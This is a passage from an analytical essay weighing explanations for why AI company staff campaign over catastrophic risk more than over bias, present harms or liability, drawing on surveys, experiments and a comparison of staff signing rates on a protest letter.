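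Fear of dying fits what the protesters say better. Jacob Coxon accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, presumably including his own. But everyone has an interest in staying alive, and most people who work on AI have never signed anything. Self-interest gives employees a reason to act only if they already believe in the danger.

### Does extreme risk distract from present harm?

Many ethics researchers think the focus on extreme risk is itself harmful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the argument that concern about hypothetical catastrophes takes attention and resources away from the harm that existing models do. Gebru considers warnings about existential risk a diversion by some of the same people who invest heavily in AI companies, and she doubts the credibility of anyone who praises AI's potential one moment and warns of its dangers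 the next. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use such warnings to look responsible, which reduces the pressure on them to deal with the damage they already cause.

Gebru's accusation fits executives who keep building AI while they warn about it better than it fits the staff who resigned.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk responded by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and argued that regulators would have to deal with both and with the connections between them. Some safety staff do care about both. Miles Brundage and the signatories of the Right to Warn letter mentioned present harms alongside catastrophes.

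An experiment supports part of this reply. Hoes and Gilardi found that showing people stories about existential risk from AI made them more worried about catastrophes without making them less worried about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). But this may not hold for company budgets. The same review notes that the experiment leaves open whether institutions shift money, expertise or regulatory attention away from current harms.

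Microsoft, Meta and Twitter made their cuts before any company had published a catastrophic-risk framework, so one version of the charge, that the frameworks caused the cuts, is wrong. The evidence on policy is mixed. OpenAI dropped manipulation from its framework in 2025, and SB 53 gave special protection only to people who report catastrophic risks. But the federal whistleblower bill would also cover smaller dangers to the public, so a campaign by people who feared extinction could protect employees who report present harm.

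The division between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is real, whoever is to blame for it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers from each field. Only the safety papers used words about catastrophic risk, while the ethics papers concentrated on bias, fairness and the effects of AI on people and society. The study also found problems that both fields work on. But a team hired mostly from safety research is unlikely to start a campaign about bias or fairness, and an ethics team would probably not have written the RSP.

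### Telling the explanations apart

Employees of several companies received "Pacing the Frontier" at the same time, so their responses can be compared. On the first evening, Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and at least five times the rate of Google DeepMind's. American law offered no better way to slow AI development at one company than at another, and extinction would threaten all their employees equally, so neither the lack of legal channels nor the wish to survive can explain the gap. Selection can explain it if people more worried about extreme risk had gone to work at Anthropic. But Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, which made signing safe and perhaps expected there. Distinguishing between these two explanations would require asking new employees about their views before they started work and again a year later.

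It's also hard to tell whether bias attracted fewer protests because companies had cut their ethics teams or because victims could use the courts, since both would have the same effect. The closest thing to a test is Google, which promised in 2021 to hire many more AI ethics researchers. No large public campaign over bias followed, which counts slightly against the idea that a lack of advocates was the main reason. But the new researchers knew what had happened to Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and fear might have kept them quiet.

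In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two-thirds of respondents thought developers should be responsible for what their systems do, so researchers' opinions don't explain the weaker pressure over liability. Among those in industry, 43% said companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, close to the 47% in universities. If staff at the leading AI companies resemble other researchers in industry, many of them share Balaji's worry about training data but haven't acted on it. They may be protecting their equity, leaving the matter to the lawyers or waiting for the courts to decide, but two resignations are too few to show which.

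Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 may provide better evidence. Once employees can sell their shares, damages against the company will cost them less. If owning shares kept them quiet about liability, some of those who sell should start to speak about it.
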